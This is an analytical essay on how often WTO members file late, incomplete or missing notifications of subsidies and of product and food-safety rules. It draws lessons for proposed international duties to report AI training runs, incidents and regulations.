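# What Missing WTO Notifications Suggest for International Duties to Notify AI Training Runs, Incidents and Regulations

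## How WTO notification duties work

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the Geneva-based body through which more than 160 governments agree on trade rules and check one another's compliance. Since it opened in 1995, its agreements have required each member government to report some of its policies to all the others, including the subsidies it pays and the food-safety and product rules it drafts. These reports are called notifications. Many members file late, and many notifications are never filed.

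Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) also ask companies and states to report on themselves, because outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company or another state's ministries. The WTO's thirty years of notifications offer a way to judge how well that might work for three AI duties. A duty to notify training runs would cover the training of AI models at or near the largest scale in use (frontier training runs), and would typically apply above a compute threshold, a set number of computing operations. A duty to notify incidents would cover events in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to it. A duty to notify regulations would require each government to tell the others about the AI safety rules it drafts or adopts.

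In a WTO notification, a government reports on its own acts. Reports of AI training runs and incidents would usually involve an extra step, because the company would report to its state, which would then report to other states or to an international body.

### What notification is for

A government knows far more about its own policies than its trading partners do. Tariffs are easy to see because they are charged at the border and anyone can compare them with the published ceiling. A tax break for a steelmaker or a new safety test for toys works inside the country, and foreign firms may learn of it only when they lose sales. Wolfe (2013), in *Letting the sun shine in at the WTO*, describes the immediate aim of the notification system as narrowing these gaps in information. Governments that know what their partners are doing can adapt, press for changes, or hold them to their commitments.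 Reporting also helps governments understand their own policies, because they often lack a full picture and have to assemble one to report.

The WTO's glossary, which Wolfe quotes, defines notification as a duty to report trade measures that "might have an effect on other Members". Wolfe calls such requirements inherently ambiguous. The government that took the measure has to judge its effect on other members, who may well object once they hear of it. A notifiable measure is one that a government must report, whether or not it does, and no outsider has a complete list of these measures.

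### One-time, regular and ad hoc duties

WTO members defined three types of notification duty in 1996, according to *WTO Notification Requirements*, a set of 2026 WTO training slides hosted by CAREC, a Central Asian economic cooperation programme. The types differ in how easily anyone can spot a missing report.

| Type | When the duty arises | Example | Can others see that a report is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
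| One-time | On joining the WTO, or within a set period | Statement of how the member carries out the agreement on product rules | Yes, every member bound by the duty owes one |
| Regular | At fixed intervals | Subsidy report | Yes, the calendar shows it, though not whether the report is complete |
| Ad hoc | When a member takes or plans a certain action | Draft product rule | Only if they learn of the action some other way |

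The WTO can therefore calculate a submission rate, the share of members owing a report that have filed one, for one-time and regular duties. It cannot do so for ad hoc duties, because nobody knows how many reports to expect. Most notification requirements are ad hoc. Of the 176 that Wolfe lists for 2011, only 42 recur on a schedule. The three AI duties would also be largely ad hoc, since each training run, incident or new rule would trigger a report, and a state that filed none might have had nothing to report.

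### One subsidy report from start to finish

Article 25 of the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (SCM Agreement) requires member governments to report their subsidies, such as grants to steelmakers. A countervailing measure is an extra import duty that offsets a foreign subsidy.

Officials first have to decide whether the grants are notifiable. Members must report every "specific" subsidy, which is roughly a financial contribution from a government that benefits the recipient and is available only to certain firms, industries or regions. The WTO's *Technical Cooperation Handbook on Notification Requirements* (1996) explains that support open to everyone, such as ordinary infrastructure, generally need not be reported, but that an older rule also requires members to report non-specific subsidies if they affect trade. These judgements are hard enough that the WTO trains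 officials to make them. The programme for a November 2026 workshop includes an exercise in which participants identify the elements of a subsidy in different scenarios (WTO, 2026).

The steel grants qualify, so the officials complete a questionnaire. They must give the form of the subsidy, its amount per unit (or, failing that, the total or annual budget), its purpose, its duration, and statistics that let others assess its effect on trade. If they omit any of these, they must explain why in the notification itself. Under Article 25.7, notifying a measure does not prejudge whether it is legal.

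Subsidy notifications are due by 30 June. The rules require members to submit a full report every third year and a shorter update in each year between, but members now submit full reports on a two-year cycle. The WTO calls these reports new and full notifications. Mong and Xiang compile the reports from the 2021 cycle in *Methodological Paper for the WTO New and Full Subsidy Notifications Database*, and the next cycle was 2023. A report that arrives after the deadline is late, and one that has not arrived is missing.

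A WTO member with no subsidies to declare must still say so in writing, in what is called a nil notification. Without this requirement, a missing notification could mean either that the member has no subsidies or that it has not reported them. A nil notification removes this doubt only when a country has no subsidies at all. In *A New Template for Notifying Subsidies to the WTO*, Steenblik and Simón (2010) noted that when a country did report subsidies, readers could not tell whether it had others that it left out. They proposed a form on which governments would have to state that specific sectors or products received no subsidies.

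Article 25.8 lets any member ask another in writing, at any time, about any subsidy it grants or why it did not consider a measure notifiable. The other member must answer "as quickly as possible and in a comprehensive manner", but there is no fixed deadline. A member that gets no proper answer can take the matter to the SCM Committee, on which every member sits. A member can also report another's unnotified subsidy to the committee if the other does not promptly notify it, which is known as counter-notification.

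The committee reviews full reports at special meetings. The WTO's *Convening Notice* (2024) lists Australia's 2023 report, along with written questions from Japan and the United Kingdom, on the agenda for 29 October 2024, sixteen months after the reporting deadline. Members may also ask at these meetings about a programme that a report omits, or about a report that a member never submitted. The review consists of questions and answers between governments, and nobody certifies that the report is complete.

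### One draft product rule from start to finish

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers technical regulations, which are mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics, the way it is made, or its labelling. Under this agreement, the duty to notify begins before a government adopts the regulation.

Under Article 2.9, a government drafting a fire-safety rule for scooter batteries must notify the draft if the rule may significantly affect other members' trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from the existing one. In *Transparency obligations under the TBT Agreement*, Prévost (2013) suggests that rules that follow international standards are exempt because governments already had a chance to shape those standards. She adds that poorer countries often struggle to take part in that work, so the exemption may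 leave them uninformed.

If both conditions hold, the government publishes a notice that it plans a rule. It also sends a notification through the Secretariat, the WTO's staff, naming the products and briefly stating the rule's objective and rationale. It must do this early enough to amend the draft. Other governments may ask for the text and comment in writing. The agreement requires only a "reasonable time" for comments. The WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, the handbook's chapter on product rules, puts this at normally 60 days. The drafting government must discuss the comments on request and take them into account, but it does not have to accept them. It must publish the adopted rule promptly and, except in urgent cases, leave a reasonable interval before the rule takes effect so that foreign producers can adapt.

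The duty applies at the draft stage because exporters bear the cost of rules made by governments that do not answer to them. Prévost calls this the "external accountability gap", a term from the political scientist Robert Keohane. Advance notice lets exporters comment through their own governments while the regulator can still change the rule, and it can prevent a legal dispute later.

Late notification is harder to establish for food safety and product rules than for subsidies, because there is no calendar deadline and governments can disagree about what counts as an early stage. If a government never notifies a rule, its trading partners may hear of it from an exporter and raise a specific trade concern, which is a complaint or question in committee that stops short of a legal dispute. Wolfe points out that the term "specific trade concern" appears in none of the WTO agreements. The practice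 grew out of questions that governments asked in the committees on food safety and product rules from their first meetings in 1995.

Two provisions on scope would matter a good deal if AI negotiators copied them. Members must notify state or provincial rules as well as national ones, unless a rule is substantially the same as a national rule they have already notified, but they do not have to notify city rules. Under the wording of Article 10.8, each member also decides for itself whether disclosing information would be contrary to its essential security interests, and may withhold the information if so.

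### Food-safety rules and the emergency procedure

The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, governs rules that protect food safety and animal and plant health. The TBT Agreement excludes these rules, but Article 7 and Annex B of the SPS Agreement set out much the same sequence of draft, notice, comment and publication, with a similar test for when members must notify. A member must notify a draft that is not substantially the same as an international standard and may significantly affect trade.

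The SPS Committee goes further than the treaty in its recommended procedures, collected in WTO (2021), which add no new legal obligations. It encourages members to notify even rules that match an international standard if they expect a significant effect on trade. It also suggests how to judge that effect, for instance by looking at the value of the imports concerned and how hard it would be for producers abroad, especially in developing countries, to comply.

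When a government faces an urgent threat to health, like a cattle disease outbreak, Annex B allows it to adopt a measure, such as a ban on livestock imports, without first waiting 60 days for comments. It may skip the advance steps it finds necessary to skip, but it must notify the measure immediately, explain the urgent problem, supply the text on request, and consider comments afterwards. The SPS Committee provides a separate form for these emergency notifications. The TBT Agreement has a parallel procedure, which extends to urgent problems of safety, environmental protection and national security.

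A government's notification of what it did about an outbreak is the nearest WTO counterpart to an AI incident report. An incident duty, however, would require a report of the event itself, even if no government had yet responded to it.

### Who does what

The office that notifies the WTO can pass on only what it learns from the ministry responsible for the measure. An agriculture ministry drafts the pesticide limit and an industry ministry pays the steel grants, but neither normally deals with the WTO directly. The SPS and TBT Agreements require each member to designate a central government authority responsible for notifying, and to maintain an enquiry point, an office that answers questions from abroad. Some members give both jobs to one office.

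The Secretariat receives notifications through its Central Registry of Notifications, then has them translated and published. Each year the registry sends every member a list of the regular reports it owes, and later reminds members of any still outstanding. The registry has no such list for ad hoc duties. The Secretariat cannot investigate omissions or compel a government to file, so other governments have to raise questions in committee.

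Missing a deadline carries no automatic penalty, and the WTO does not fine members or suspend their votes for it. According to the 1996 handbook, a member that fails to notify subsidies risks questions in the committee and, potentially, a legal dispute. Both depend on another government choosing to act. Disputes over notification have been rare. Prévost records that the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, first interpreted the TBT Agreement's transparency provisions in *US – Clove Cigarettes*, a case that ended in 2012, seventeen years after the agreement took effect.

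The SCM Agreement attached rewards to a few notifications. A developing country that subsidised a privatisation, for example by forgiving a state firm's debts, could shield the programme from certain legal challenges by notifying it. Members get no comparable benefit from filing ordinary subsidy reports. When the SCM Committee met on 30 April 2026, its chair, Jungsoo Hur, voiced concern about low compliance and "strongly encouraged" members to submit their outstanding reports as soon as possible, according to the WTO's *Transparency on subsidies remains central focus of SCM Committee* (2026).

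## Subsidy notifications: how many are late and how many never arrive

Subsidy reports give the clearest measure of missing WTO notifications, because every member must file one and all are due on the same day. The Secretariat updates a compendium of submission rates twice a year, and the chair of the SCM Committee presents the main figures to members. According to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026), the chair, Raimondas Alisauskas, told the committee on 30 October 2026 that 73 members had filed the full report due on 30 June 2025 and 93 had not. The submission rate was 77% for the 1995 cycle and 44% for 2025.

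### The decline since 1995

Those two percentages probably overstate the decline, because members have had about three decades to file their 1995 reports and only sixteen months to file for 2025. Late reports keep arriving for years, so the newest cycle tends to look the worst. The counts that successive chairs gave the committee allow a fairer comparison of cycles at the same age.

Sharon Atieno reported the counts from two 2019 meetings for the Kenyan news site ScienceAfrica. Later counts appear in Mercojuris' *OMC califica de bajo nivel de cumplimiento de las prescripciones* (October 2020), Graces Community's *Les membres expriment des préoccupations au sujet du manque de transparence* (April 2021), WTTL's *Turmoil at WTO over Subsidy Notifications and Environmental Policy Investigations* (spring 2024) and ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency*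 (2026). The last row also draws on the October 2026 meeting.

| Cycle (reports due 30 June) | Members that had not filed, at successive counts |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 55 (April 2019) |
| 2015 | 62 (April 2019), 60 (late 2019), 58 (October 2020), 57 (April 2021) |
| 2017 | 77 (April 2019), 72 (late 2019), 68 (October 2020), 67 (April 2021) |
| 2019 | 95 (at the deadline), 83 (October 2020), 80 (April 2021) |
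| 2021 | 80 (April 2026) |
| 2023 | 90 (spring 2024), 78 (April 2026) |
| 2025 | 100 (April 2026), 93 (October 2026) |

In later cycles, fewer members have usually filed by the same point after the deadline. About ten months after the deadline, 90 members had not filed for 2023 and 100 had not filed for 2025. At sixteen months, 83 had not filed for 2019 and 93 had not filed for 2025, for submission rates of 49% and 44%. Filing was also slightly worse for 2017 than for 2015 at the same point, and slightly worse for 2019 than for 2017. The decline has not been steady, because in April 2026 fewer reports were missing for 2023 than for 2021, although members had had two years less to file them.

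Growth in membership explains part of the long-term fall in the percentage of members meeting their notification duties. *Transparency at the WTO* (2020), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses subsidy reports to show that the number of members meeting these duties had stayed about the same while new members joined. Membership growth does not explain the recent decline, because membership rose only from 164 to 166 between the 2019 and 2025 cycles, while the number of members that had filed after sixteen months dropped from 81 to 73.

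### Separating late reports from missing ones

Some of the 93 reports outstanding in October 2026 will arrive eventually and others never will. The 2019 cycle offers the best estimate of how many fall into each group, because the chair at the time said how many members had met the deadline. Atieno reported that only 69 of the 164 members had filed by 30 June 2019.

That left 95 reports outstanding. By April 2021, 22 months later, 80 were still missing, so 15 members had filed late. Older cycles suggest what probably happened next. For 2017, the number of missing reports fell by 10 between month 22 and month 46. For 2015, it fell by 5 between month 46 and month 70. If the 2019 cycle went the same way, the sum is:

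95 − 15 − 10 − 5 = 65 reports still missing almost six years after the deadline.

On this estimate, about 42% of members filed on time, 18% filed late, and 40% had still not filed. A member that missed the deadline was roughly twice as likely to have filed nothing as to have filed late.

This estimate is rough because it combines three cycles, and it probably understates how many members fail to file in later ones. In April 2026, nearly five years after the 2021 deadline, 80 members had still not filed for that year, compared with the 65 to 70 implied by the 2019 estimate.

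The number of missing reports for the 2025 cycle fell from 100 in April 2026 to 93 in October, so about seven members filed in six months. At that pace, the last report would arrive in 2033, but filing slows as a cycle ages, so the 2021 cycle is a better guide. If the 2025 cycle still has 80 reports missing at the same age, only 13 of the 93 remaining members will file between October 2026 and April 2030. About half of the membership would then have reported, as is already true of the 2021 and 2023 cycles.

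Reports that arrive very late are less useful to other governments. The next full report is due on 30 June 2027, so if a 2025 report arrives after that date, readers should already have the newer one. Some members also file several overdue reports in one document. The committee's agenda for October 2024, which Taiwan's National Development Council keeps online, lists one document from the Democratic Republic of Congo that covered several cycles and one from Uruguay that covered both 2021 and 2023. Large economies have done this too. An older agenda on the same site shows that China's report for 2013 came in a document that covered more than one cycle. Filing in bulk raises the submission rate for every cycle the document covers, but the information for the earlier cycles comes years late.

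### What the submission rate counts

A nil notification counts towards the submission rate just as a full report does, so the rate is higher than the share of members that have reported any subsidies. Mong and Xiang's database of the 2021 cycle leaves out nil notifications, and in May 2023 it held reports from 64 members, or 39% of the membership. By April 2026, 84 members had filed for 2021, and the 20 not in the database had either filed a nil notification or sent their report after it was compiled.

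The European Union has an even larger effect on the count. The EU and its 27 member states are all WTO members, and the compendium's total of 166 includes each of them. The EU files one report with a separate addendum for each state. In April 2026 the committee reviewed the EU's 2025 report and the addenda for 23 member states. The addenda for Croatia, Luxembourg, Portugal and Romania followed in October. The EU and its member states therefore make up 28 of the 73 members that have filed for 2025. Outside the EU, 45 of 138 members have filed, or 33%.

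Other committees may count the EU differently. According to the WTO training slides hosted by CAREC, this is the only difference in method among the committees. It can move the subsidy rate by eleven percentage points, so anyone comparing submission rates across WTO agreements needs to check it first.

### Incomplete reports

A report can also arrive on time but leave things out, which the submission rate does not measure. The same slides list timeliness, quality and completeness as further dimensions of compliance. According to the slides, the Secretariat does not have some of the necessary data in database form, and some judgements are for members alone to make.

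In November 2026 the Council for Trade in Goods, which oversees the WTO's committees on goods, asked the Secretariat for a yearly report on 92 notification requirements, with submission rates and indicators of timeliness. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) does not mention an indicator of completeness.

The subsidy questionnaire has ten standard questions for each programme. When Mong and Xiang turned the reports into a spreadsheet, they found that members had reworded, merged or skipped some questions and left others blank. Not all of this matters. Norway skips the question about the programme's title because its headings already give it, and members very often leave question 8 blank because it only combines questions 3 to 7. But the answers vary so much that Mong and Xiang had to match them to the questions by hand, and a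 reader who wanted to find every programme with no stated amount would have to do much the same.

Subsidies paid by provinces and cities are even harder to check. China's 2021 report has a section on subsidies below the level of central government, with an attached list of the legal documents behind them. But a reader would need a separate list of what each province pays to know whether China reported all its local programmes.

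In 2019 members tried to judge how complete the notifications were by looking at particular industries. Atieno reported that the EU told the committee only 25 members had reported any fisheries subsidies, and called the situation "downright dismal". Not every member subsidises fishing, but Canada also thought the number of reports was low. For aluminium, members could compare notifications with an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, which had found that 17 aluminium firms received up to $70 billion in government support between 2013 and 2017. Japan noted that most of this information came from the companies' own reports and not from governments.

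The aluminium figure does not measure how much governments failed to notify. Several members responded to it by asking for better rules on state-owned firms and state-backed lenders, which suggests that the existing rules do not clearly cover some of the support. Still, the researchers learned more from company accounts than from over two decades of notifications. Researchers may likewise learn more about AI training runs from companies' publications and electricity use than from state reports.

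### Counting members or weighting them by trade

The submission rate gives Lesotho the same weight as the United States, so it is the wrong measure for a trading partner that wants to know how much of the world's subsidised production the reports cover. Coverage looks much better if large economies count for more.

Most of the largest economies have filed for 2025. The April 2026 review included reports from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the October review added Mexico and Thailand. Canada, China, the EU, Japan and the United States alone accounted for about 58% of world exports and 67% of world GDP in 2021. The 2025 submission rate would therefore be at least 58% if weighted by exports and at least 67% if weighted by GDP, compared with 44% when each member counts once.

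Some big economies are missing from both reviews, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. The two reviews cover 63 of the 73 members that have filed, so a few of these five may have filed reports that the committee reviewed at another meeting. India was behind on earlier cycles, since the committee was still reviewing India's outstanding reports in October 2026.

Hoda (2023), in *WTO Reform*, came to a similar conclusion from a longer record. Anwarul Hoda, a former deputy director-general of the WTO, used the Secretariat's data up to the end of 2022 to calculate how often different groups of members had met their recurring notification duties. He judged the record of the fifty or so largest traders "reasonably satisfactory". He called compliance on subsidies, anti-dumping and countervailing duties "splendid" among the G20 members he examined, except for South Africa's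 subsidy reports. He counted a report as submitted however late it arrived, so his percentages are of little use for measuring lateness.

The poorest members did far worse. Of the 35 members the United Nations classes as least developed, 22 filed no subsidy report at all for the four cycles from 2015 to 2021. They could account for about a quarter of the 80 reports still missing for 2021. Developing countries that are neither among the poorest nor among the biggest traders must therefore owe most of the rest. Some small or poor members do report, however. Hoda found that almost all the members of Caricom, the Caribbean community, had a good record on subsidy reports, and Burkina Faso, Haiti and Lesotho have all filed for 2025.

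Trade is only a proxy for subsidy spending, which the reports are meant to reveal. Weighting members by that spending would be better, but nobody can do it reliably because the amounts are missing from absent and incomplete reports. Under a trade-weighted rate, a large exporter that files a partial report would count as fully compliant.

### How other duties compare

Subsidy reports lag well behind other notifications about trade in goods. The submission rate for the whole goods area rose from 77.6% in 2024 to 78.7% by the end of 2025, according to Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting*. That total includes one-time duties, which members meet more often than regular ones. The least-developed members submitted 60.2% of their one-time notifications and 39.9% of their regular ones, according to CAREC's slides.

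A closer comparison is with anti-dumping duties, the extra import duties that a government charges when foreign firms sell goods more cheaply abroad than at home. Members must report on them every six months. For January to June 2026, 45 members reported anti-dumping actions and 11 reported taking none, according to the WTO's *Members review notifications, anti-dumping actions at committee meeting* (2026). Another 48 had filed a one-time statement that they had no authority able to investigate dumping and had never taken such action, which exempts them from the six-monthly reports unless their position changes.

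In total, 104 members had responded. The EU runs one anti-dumping system for all its member states, so if it counts as a single reporter, the 104 are 75% of 139 members. Counted the same way, the figure for the 2025 subsidy reports is 33%.

Much of the difference seems to come from the one-time statement, which means members with nothing to report don't have to keep filing. Without the 48 members that made one, only 56 of the 139 would have reported, or 40%. That figure is a lower bound, because some of the 48 would presumably have sent a nil report every six months if they had to. Members with no subsidies to report, by contrast, have to file a new nil report each cycle.

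Governments probably also report anti-dumping duties more reliably than subsidies because of how the duties are imposed. To impose one, a government investigates named foreign companies and then charges them at the border. The companies and their governments know about the duty, so leaving it out of a report would not hide it. A single authority usually runs the investigation and already has the records needed for the report. A subsidy may come from any ministry or province, and foreign competitors may never hear of it.

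Countervailing duties, which governments use against foreign subsidies, share these features. The committee reviewed six-monthly reports from 13 members in April 2026 and from the same 13 plus Türkiye in October. The small number of reports does not by itself indicate a problem, because few members use these duties. But the chair again asked for regular and timely reports, so there are some gaps here too.

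Large economies do poorly on some kinds of report. Hoda found that Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States all fell short on the annual questionnaire about import licences, which he considered outdated and unnecessarily long. Indonesia and South Africa had long failed to file any reports on their import and export quotas. These governments' trade ministries know the rules well, and most of them report their subsidies.

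## Food-safety and product rules: many notifications, unknown gaps

Governments notify food-safety and product rules far more often than subsidies. In 2025, WTO members sent a record 5,206 notifications of new or changed product rules (TBT). They sent 2,496 food-safety (SPS) notifications that year, up 16% from 2,147 in 2024, according to Food Safety News' *Overall SPS notices up but EU submissions fall* (2026). But these duties apply only when a government introduces or changes a measure, and the number of such measures is unknown, so there is no submission rate to compare with the 44% for subsidies.

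### Who files

A record 70 WTO members, 42% of the membership, submitted notifications of food, animal or plant health (SPS) measures in 2024, according to Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025). Some of the other 96 probably had little to notify. The EU makes most of its food law in Brussels and notifies it centrally, so its 27 member states have fewer such rules of their own. But even if the 96 include all 27 of those states, that leaves 69 members outside the EU that filed nothing. Some of them are very small, and some may adopt international standards, which the treaty lets them do without notifying. It still seems unlikely that all 69 went a year without drafting a single SPS rule that mattered to trade.

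The number of WTO members that file notifications is growing slowly. According to the WTO's *10 Key Results from 2020*, 63 members filed in 2020, and 129 had filed at least once since 1995. The other 35 had never filed. Cambodia sent its first SPS notifications in 2024, twenty years after it joined the WTO.

A few members file most notifications about product rules. In a late-2025 monitoring report, the WTO counted 2,718 new TBT notifications from October 2024 through September 2025, three of them specifically about AI. Members also sent 1,789 follow-ups, which correct or update earlier notifications. The record of 5,206 for 2025 must include follow-ups, since the two periods share nine months and members could hardly have sent some 2,500 new notifications in the remaining three.

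| Member | New TBT notifications, October 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tanzania | 232 |
| Kenya | 223 |
| Rwanda | 214 |
| China | 207 |
| Uganda | 204 |
| Burundi | 145 |
| Malawi | 139 |
| United States | 90 |
| South Korea | 87 |
| European Union | 77 |

The WTO says these ten members filed 47% of the total, but their counts add up to 1,618, or 60%. The six African members filed 1,157, or 43%, while the United States, South Korea and the EU together filed 9%. Cernat calculated in *How Valuable Is WTO Transparency* that about 60 members had averaged less than one TBT notification a year since 1995.

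African members have also moved up the ranking for SPS notifications. In 2020 Tanzania was the only least-developed country among the ten biggest filers. By 2024 Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had joined it in the top ten for regular notifications, and Uganda's 155 were second only to Brazil's 219, according to Food Safety News' *EU submits more SPS notifications in 2024* (2025).

Burundi has filed more of these notifications than the United States, though it is unlikely to regulate more products. Part of the explanation is probably the East African Community, a customs union that includes Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Its members draw up common product standards, and each government must notify the WTO separately, so one regional standard can lead to five notifications. Even so, these governments file in large numbers, so poverty does not by itself prevent a country from filing,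 although many least-developed members file no subsidy reports.

### Why there is no submission rate

Suppose that governments draft M notifiable rules in a year and notify a share p of them. They also send V notifications that the treaty does not require. The total number of notifications, N, is then:

N = p × M + V

The Secretariat knows only N. SPS notifications rose from 2,147 in 2024 to 2,496 in 2025, but governments may have reported more faithfully or simply drafted more rules. If V was zero and they drafted 3,000 notifiable rules each year, the share they notified rose from 72% to 83%. If they instead drafted 3,000 in 2024 and 3,500 in 2025, the share stayed between 71% and 72%. Nobody can tell from the totals which happened. The EU's SPS filings fell in 2025, which could likewise mean fewer rules or worse reporting.

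V is not zero, since the SPS Committee encourages members to notify some rules that match international standards. *Study of APEC Economies' Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Notifications* (Valverde, Chan and colleagues, 2019) examined a random sample of notifications from members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. Of the 536 regular notifications in the sample, 49% concerned a measure based on an international standard, so many may have been voluntary.

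Members also notify measures that make trade easier, such as simpler certificates, and the WTO reports that these notifications rose from 155 in 2017 to 372 in 2020. *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (WTO, 2026) reports that the TBT Committee adopted guidelines in November 2026 to help members share information voluntarily through notifications. Exporters may well benefit, but any extra notifications will raise the total without filling a gap in what members have to report.

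The number of notifications also depends on how governments divide up their rules. Valverde and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis in which Kallummal found that some members sent many notifications on the same date with almost the same objective. A government that splits one reform into twenty notifications looks more transparent than one that covers it in a single notification.

The yearly report that the Goods Council ordered in November 2026 will not solve this problem. The WTO says the report will analyse both notification flows and submission rates, but the Secretariat can calculate only the flows for draft food and product rules.

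### Looking for the missing rules

One way to find unnotified rules is to check every rule a government has adopted against its notifications. In 2012, the legal scholar Chris Downes did this for the EU's food-safety measures from 2008 to ask whether the 10,000th SPS notification was a cause for celebration. He identified the measures by going day by day through the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Because governments must notify before they adopt a rule, he searched for matching notifications from August 2007 to the end of 2008.

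The unnotified EU food-safety measures in Downes's breakdown add up to 50. The EU sent 49 SPS notifications that year, and those covered animal and plant health as well as food.

The number of breaches depends on how one reads the treaty, so it would be wrong to conclude that the EU met half of its obligations. Twelve of the 50 measures authorised novel foods or genetically modified (GM) foods. The SPS duty covers only measures that apply generally, and in a dispute over GM crops that ended in 2006, a WTO panel held that decisions on individual applications fell outside it. Another 17 allowed particular countries to export meat or fish to the EU, or approved plans for monitoring residues, which exporters have less reason to object to. The remaining 21 include six that set limits on residues or contaminants, the kind of rule most likely to stop a shipment at the border. The count of missing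 notifications can therefore range from 21 to 50 depending on the legal reading, even when one person has checked every measure.

Downes also checked whether other governments had complained about the measures he found to be unnotified. He reviewed the trade concerns that members had raised about EU food measures since 2008 and their comments in the WTO's 2009 and 2011 reviews of EU trade policy. Members made many criticisms, but none concerned the unnotified measures. Whether these measures did little harm or nobody noticed them, a government that relied on complaints to find missing notifications would have missed them all.

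He could do the audit only because the EU publishes its laws in one place, and he still thought he might have missed some. A similar check on a government that issues its rules through scattered ministry circulars would take much longer, and finding no gaps would be weaker evidence that none exist. The method is therefore hard to extend to the members that file the fewest notifications, since many of them probably also publish the least.

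The EU's member states appeared to notify very little. Downes found only three national notifications, all of them Dutch proposals. Some national rules, like Slovenia's hygiene requirements for dairies on high mountains, would hardly matter to foreign exporters. But under a separate European duty, the European Commission received 787 draft technical regulations from EU members and a few neighbouring countries between October 2024 and September 2025. Many of these would not need to go to the WTO, because they follow an international standard or barely affect trade. Someone could estimate a submission rate for most of Europe by identifying the drafts that do need to go and searching for each one among the TBT notifications. The EU's own 77 TBT notifications in the same twelve months can't be used for this estimate, because they concern EU-wide rules.

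The EU sent 147 SPS notifications in 2024, three times as many as in 2008, although the two counts may treat follow-ups differently. Better reporting may account for some of the increase, because EU officials wrote a detailed manual in 2011 to make notification more consistent. Estimating how much would require a second audit like Downes's.

Surveys of companies might reveal unnotified rules, because exporters have to comply with rules whether or not a government has notified them. Valverde and colleagues used replies from 44 companies about how they used the notification system and what they thought of it, so the replies do not provide a count of missing rules. They do suggest that many companies would not notice a missing notification. Seventeen of the 44 (39%) did not know that the SPS notification system existed, and companies more often learned about new rules from their own government,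 trade associations or business partners.

In an earlier survey by APEC's business council, which Valverde and colleagues quote, 69% of government respondents thought that regulations were simple and transparent, while 80% of businesses found them difficult and unclear. Businesses might find a rule difficult and unclear even if the government had notified it perfectly, so the survey is no substitute for comparing notifications with the rules themselves.

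### Late notices and short deadlines

A notification of a draft rule is late if it arrives when comments can no longer change the text. The WTO's recommended form allows for this, with a field for the title of the proposed regulation or, "in the case of late submissions", the adopted one.

Downes found, for example, that the EU notified a measure on 24 December 2008, twelve days after its member states had approved it. When the EU did report that a final regulation had been published, it took between three and 119 days.

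Readers often cannot tell whether a notification is late. The form asks when a rule will be adopted and when it will take effect, but in the APEC sample of notifications from 2014 to 2017, only 23% gave a proposed adoption date and 61% did not say when the rule would take effect. Some regulators may have good reason to leave the adoption date open, because they have yet to consider comments. But a foreign company that sees no date cannot know whether the government has months of drafting ahead or has already decided.

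Governments did better on comment periods. Valverde and colleagues found that 47% of notifications allowed the recommended 60 days, 11% allowed more, 7% allowed fewer, and 5% gave no usable date. The other 30% were exempt because the measure made trade easier or followed an international standard. Valverde and colleagues counted these as compliant, for a compliance rate of 88%. Without them, the rate is 83%, with 10% allowing too little time and 7% giving no usable date.

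The exemptions depend on governments describing their own measures correctly. In a WTO survey, 32% of responding members named the label "trade-facilitating" as one of the main problems with the notifications they received. As part of a wider revision of the SPS Committee's procedures, Chile, Morocco, Norway and the EU had proposed that the Committee define the term, but members did not accept the proposal.

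Under the recommended procedures, governments should normally wait at least six months after adopting a rule before it takes effect. In the APEC sample, 12% of notifications gave a shorter period without claiming an exemption, and fewer than 2% gave six months or more. Most notifications gave no date, so neither figure gives a compliance rate.

A government could label an ordinary rule as an emergency to avoid the advance comment period, but there is little sign that this happens on a large scale. APEC members sent 188 emergency notifications in the four years, compared with 2,461 regular ones. Worldwide, 93% of emergency notifications in 2024 concerned animal health, according to Food Safety News. Outbreaks of animal disease are the standard reason for using the emergency route.

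Valverde and colleagues read 147 of the 188 emergency notifications and found that 33 lacked a clear explanation of why the government had to act urgently. Only two gave a duration for the measure, although emergency measures are supposed to be temporary. Members can send a follow-up when they lift an import ban, but the sample contained only about 19 of these. Exporters could not tell from the other notifications whether a ban was still in force.

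None of these figures includes rules that governments never notified, and none is recent. However, Food Safety News reported in 2025 that missing, late and incomplete notifications were still a concern.

### What the notifications leave out

Even a government that notifies on time may give foreign companies little information. Valverde and colleagues compared each notification with the SPS Committee's recommendations on how to fill in the form. The average score was 74% for regular notifications and 84% for emergency ones. But governments scored 100% on four items that are hard to get wrong, such as the name of the notifying member. Without those items, the averages fall to 59% and 75%.

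The summary table gives 47% for comment periods, which counts only notifications that allowed exactly 60 days. But the 74% average can be reproduced only with the 88% figure, which also counts longer periods and exemptions. The higher figure makes more sense, since a government should not score lower for allowing extra time.

| What the notification provided | Regular (536) | Emergency (147) |
|---|---|---|
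| Objective of the measure | 95% | 85% |
| Working link to the text | 72% | 77% |
| Clear description of the products | 53% | 26% |
| Outline of the specific requirements | 36% | 65% |
| Tariff numbers of the products | 19% | 41% |
| Likely effects on trade | 14% | 63% |
| Enough detail to understand the measure | 11% | 56% |

The 14% figure for trade effects stands out because a likely effect on trade triggers the duty to notify. In most cases, officials had presumably considered whether the rule would affect trade but did not report their assessment. Some of the notifications were voluntary, and the committee asks for trade effects only "to the extent possible", so an omission is not necessarily a breach. Emergency notifications described trade effects much more often, probably because most of them announced import restrictions, which had an obvious effect on trade.

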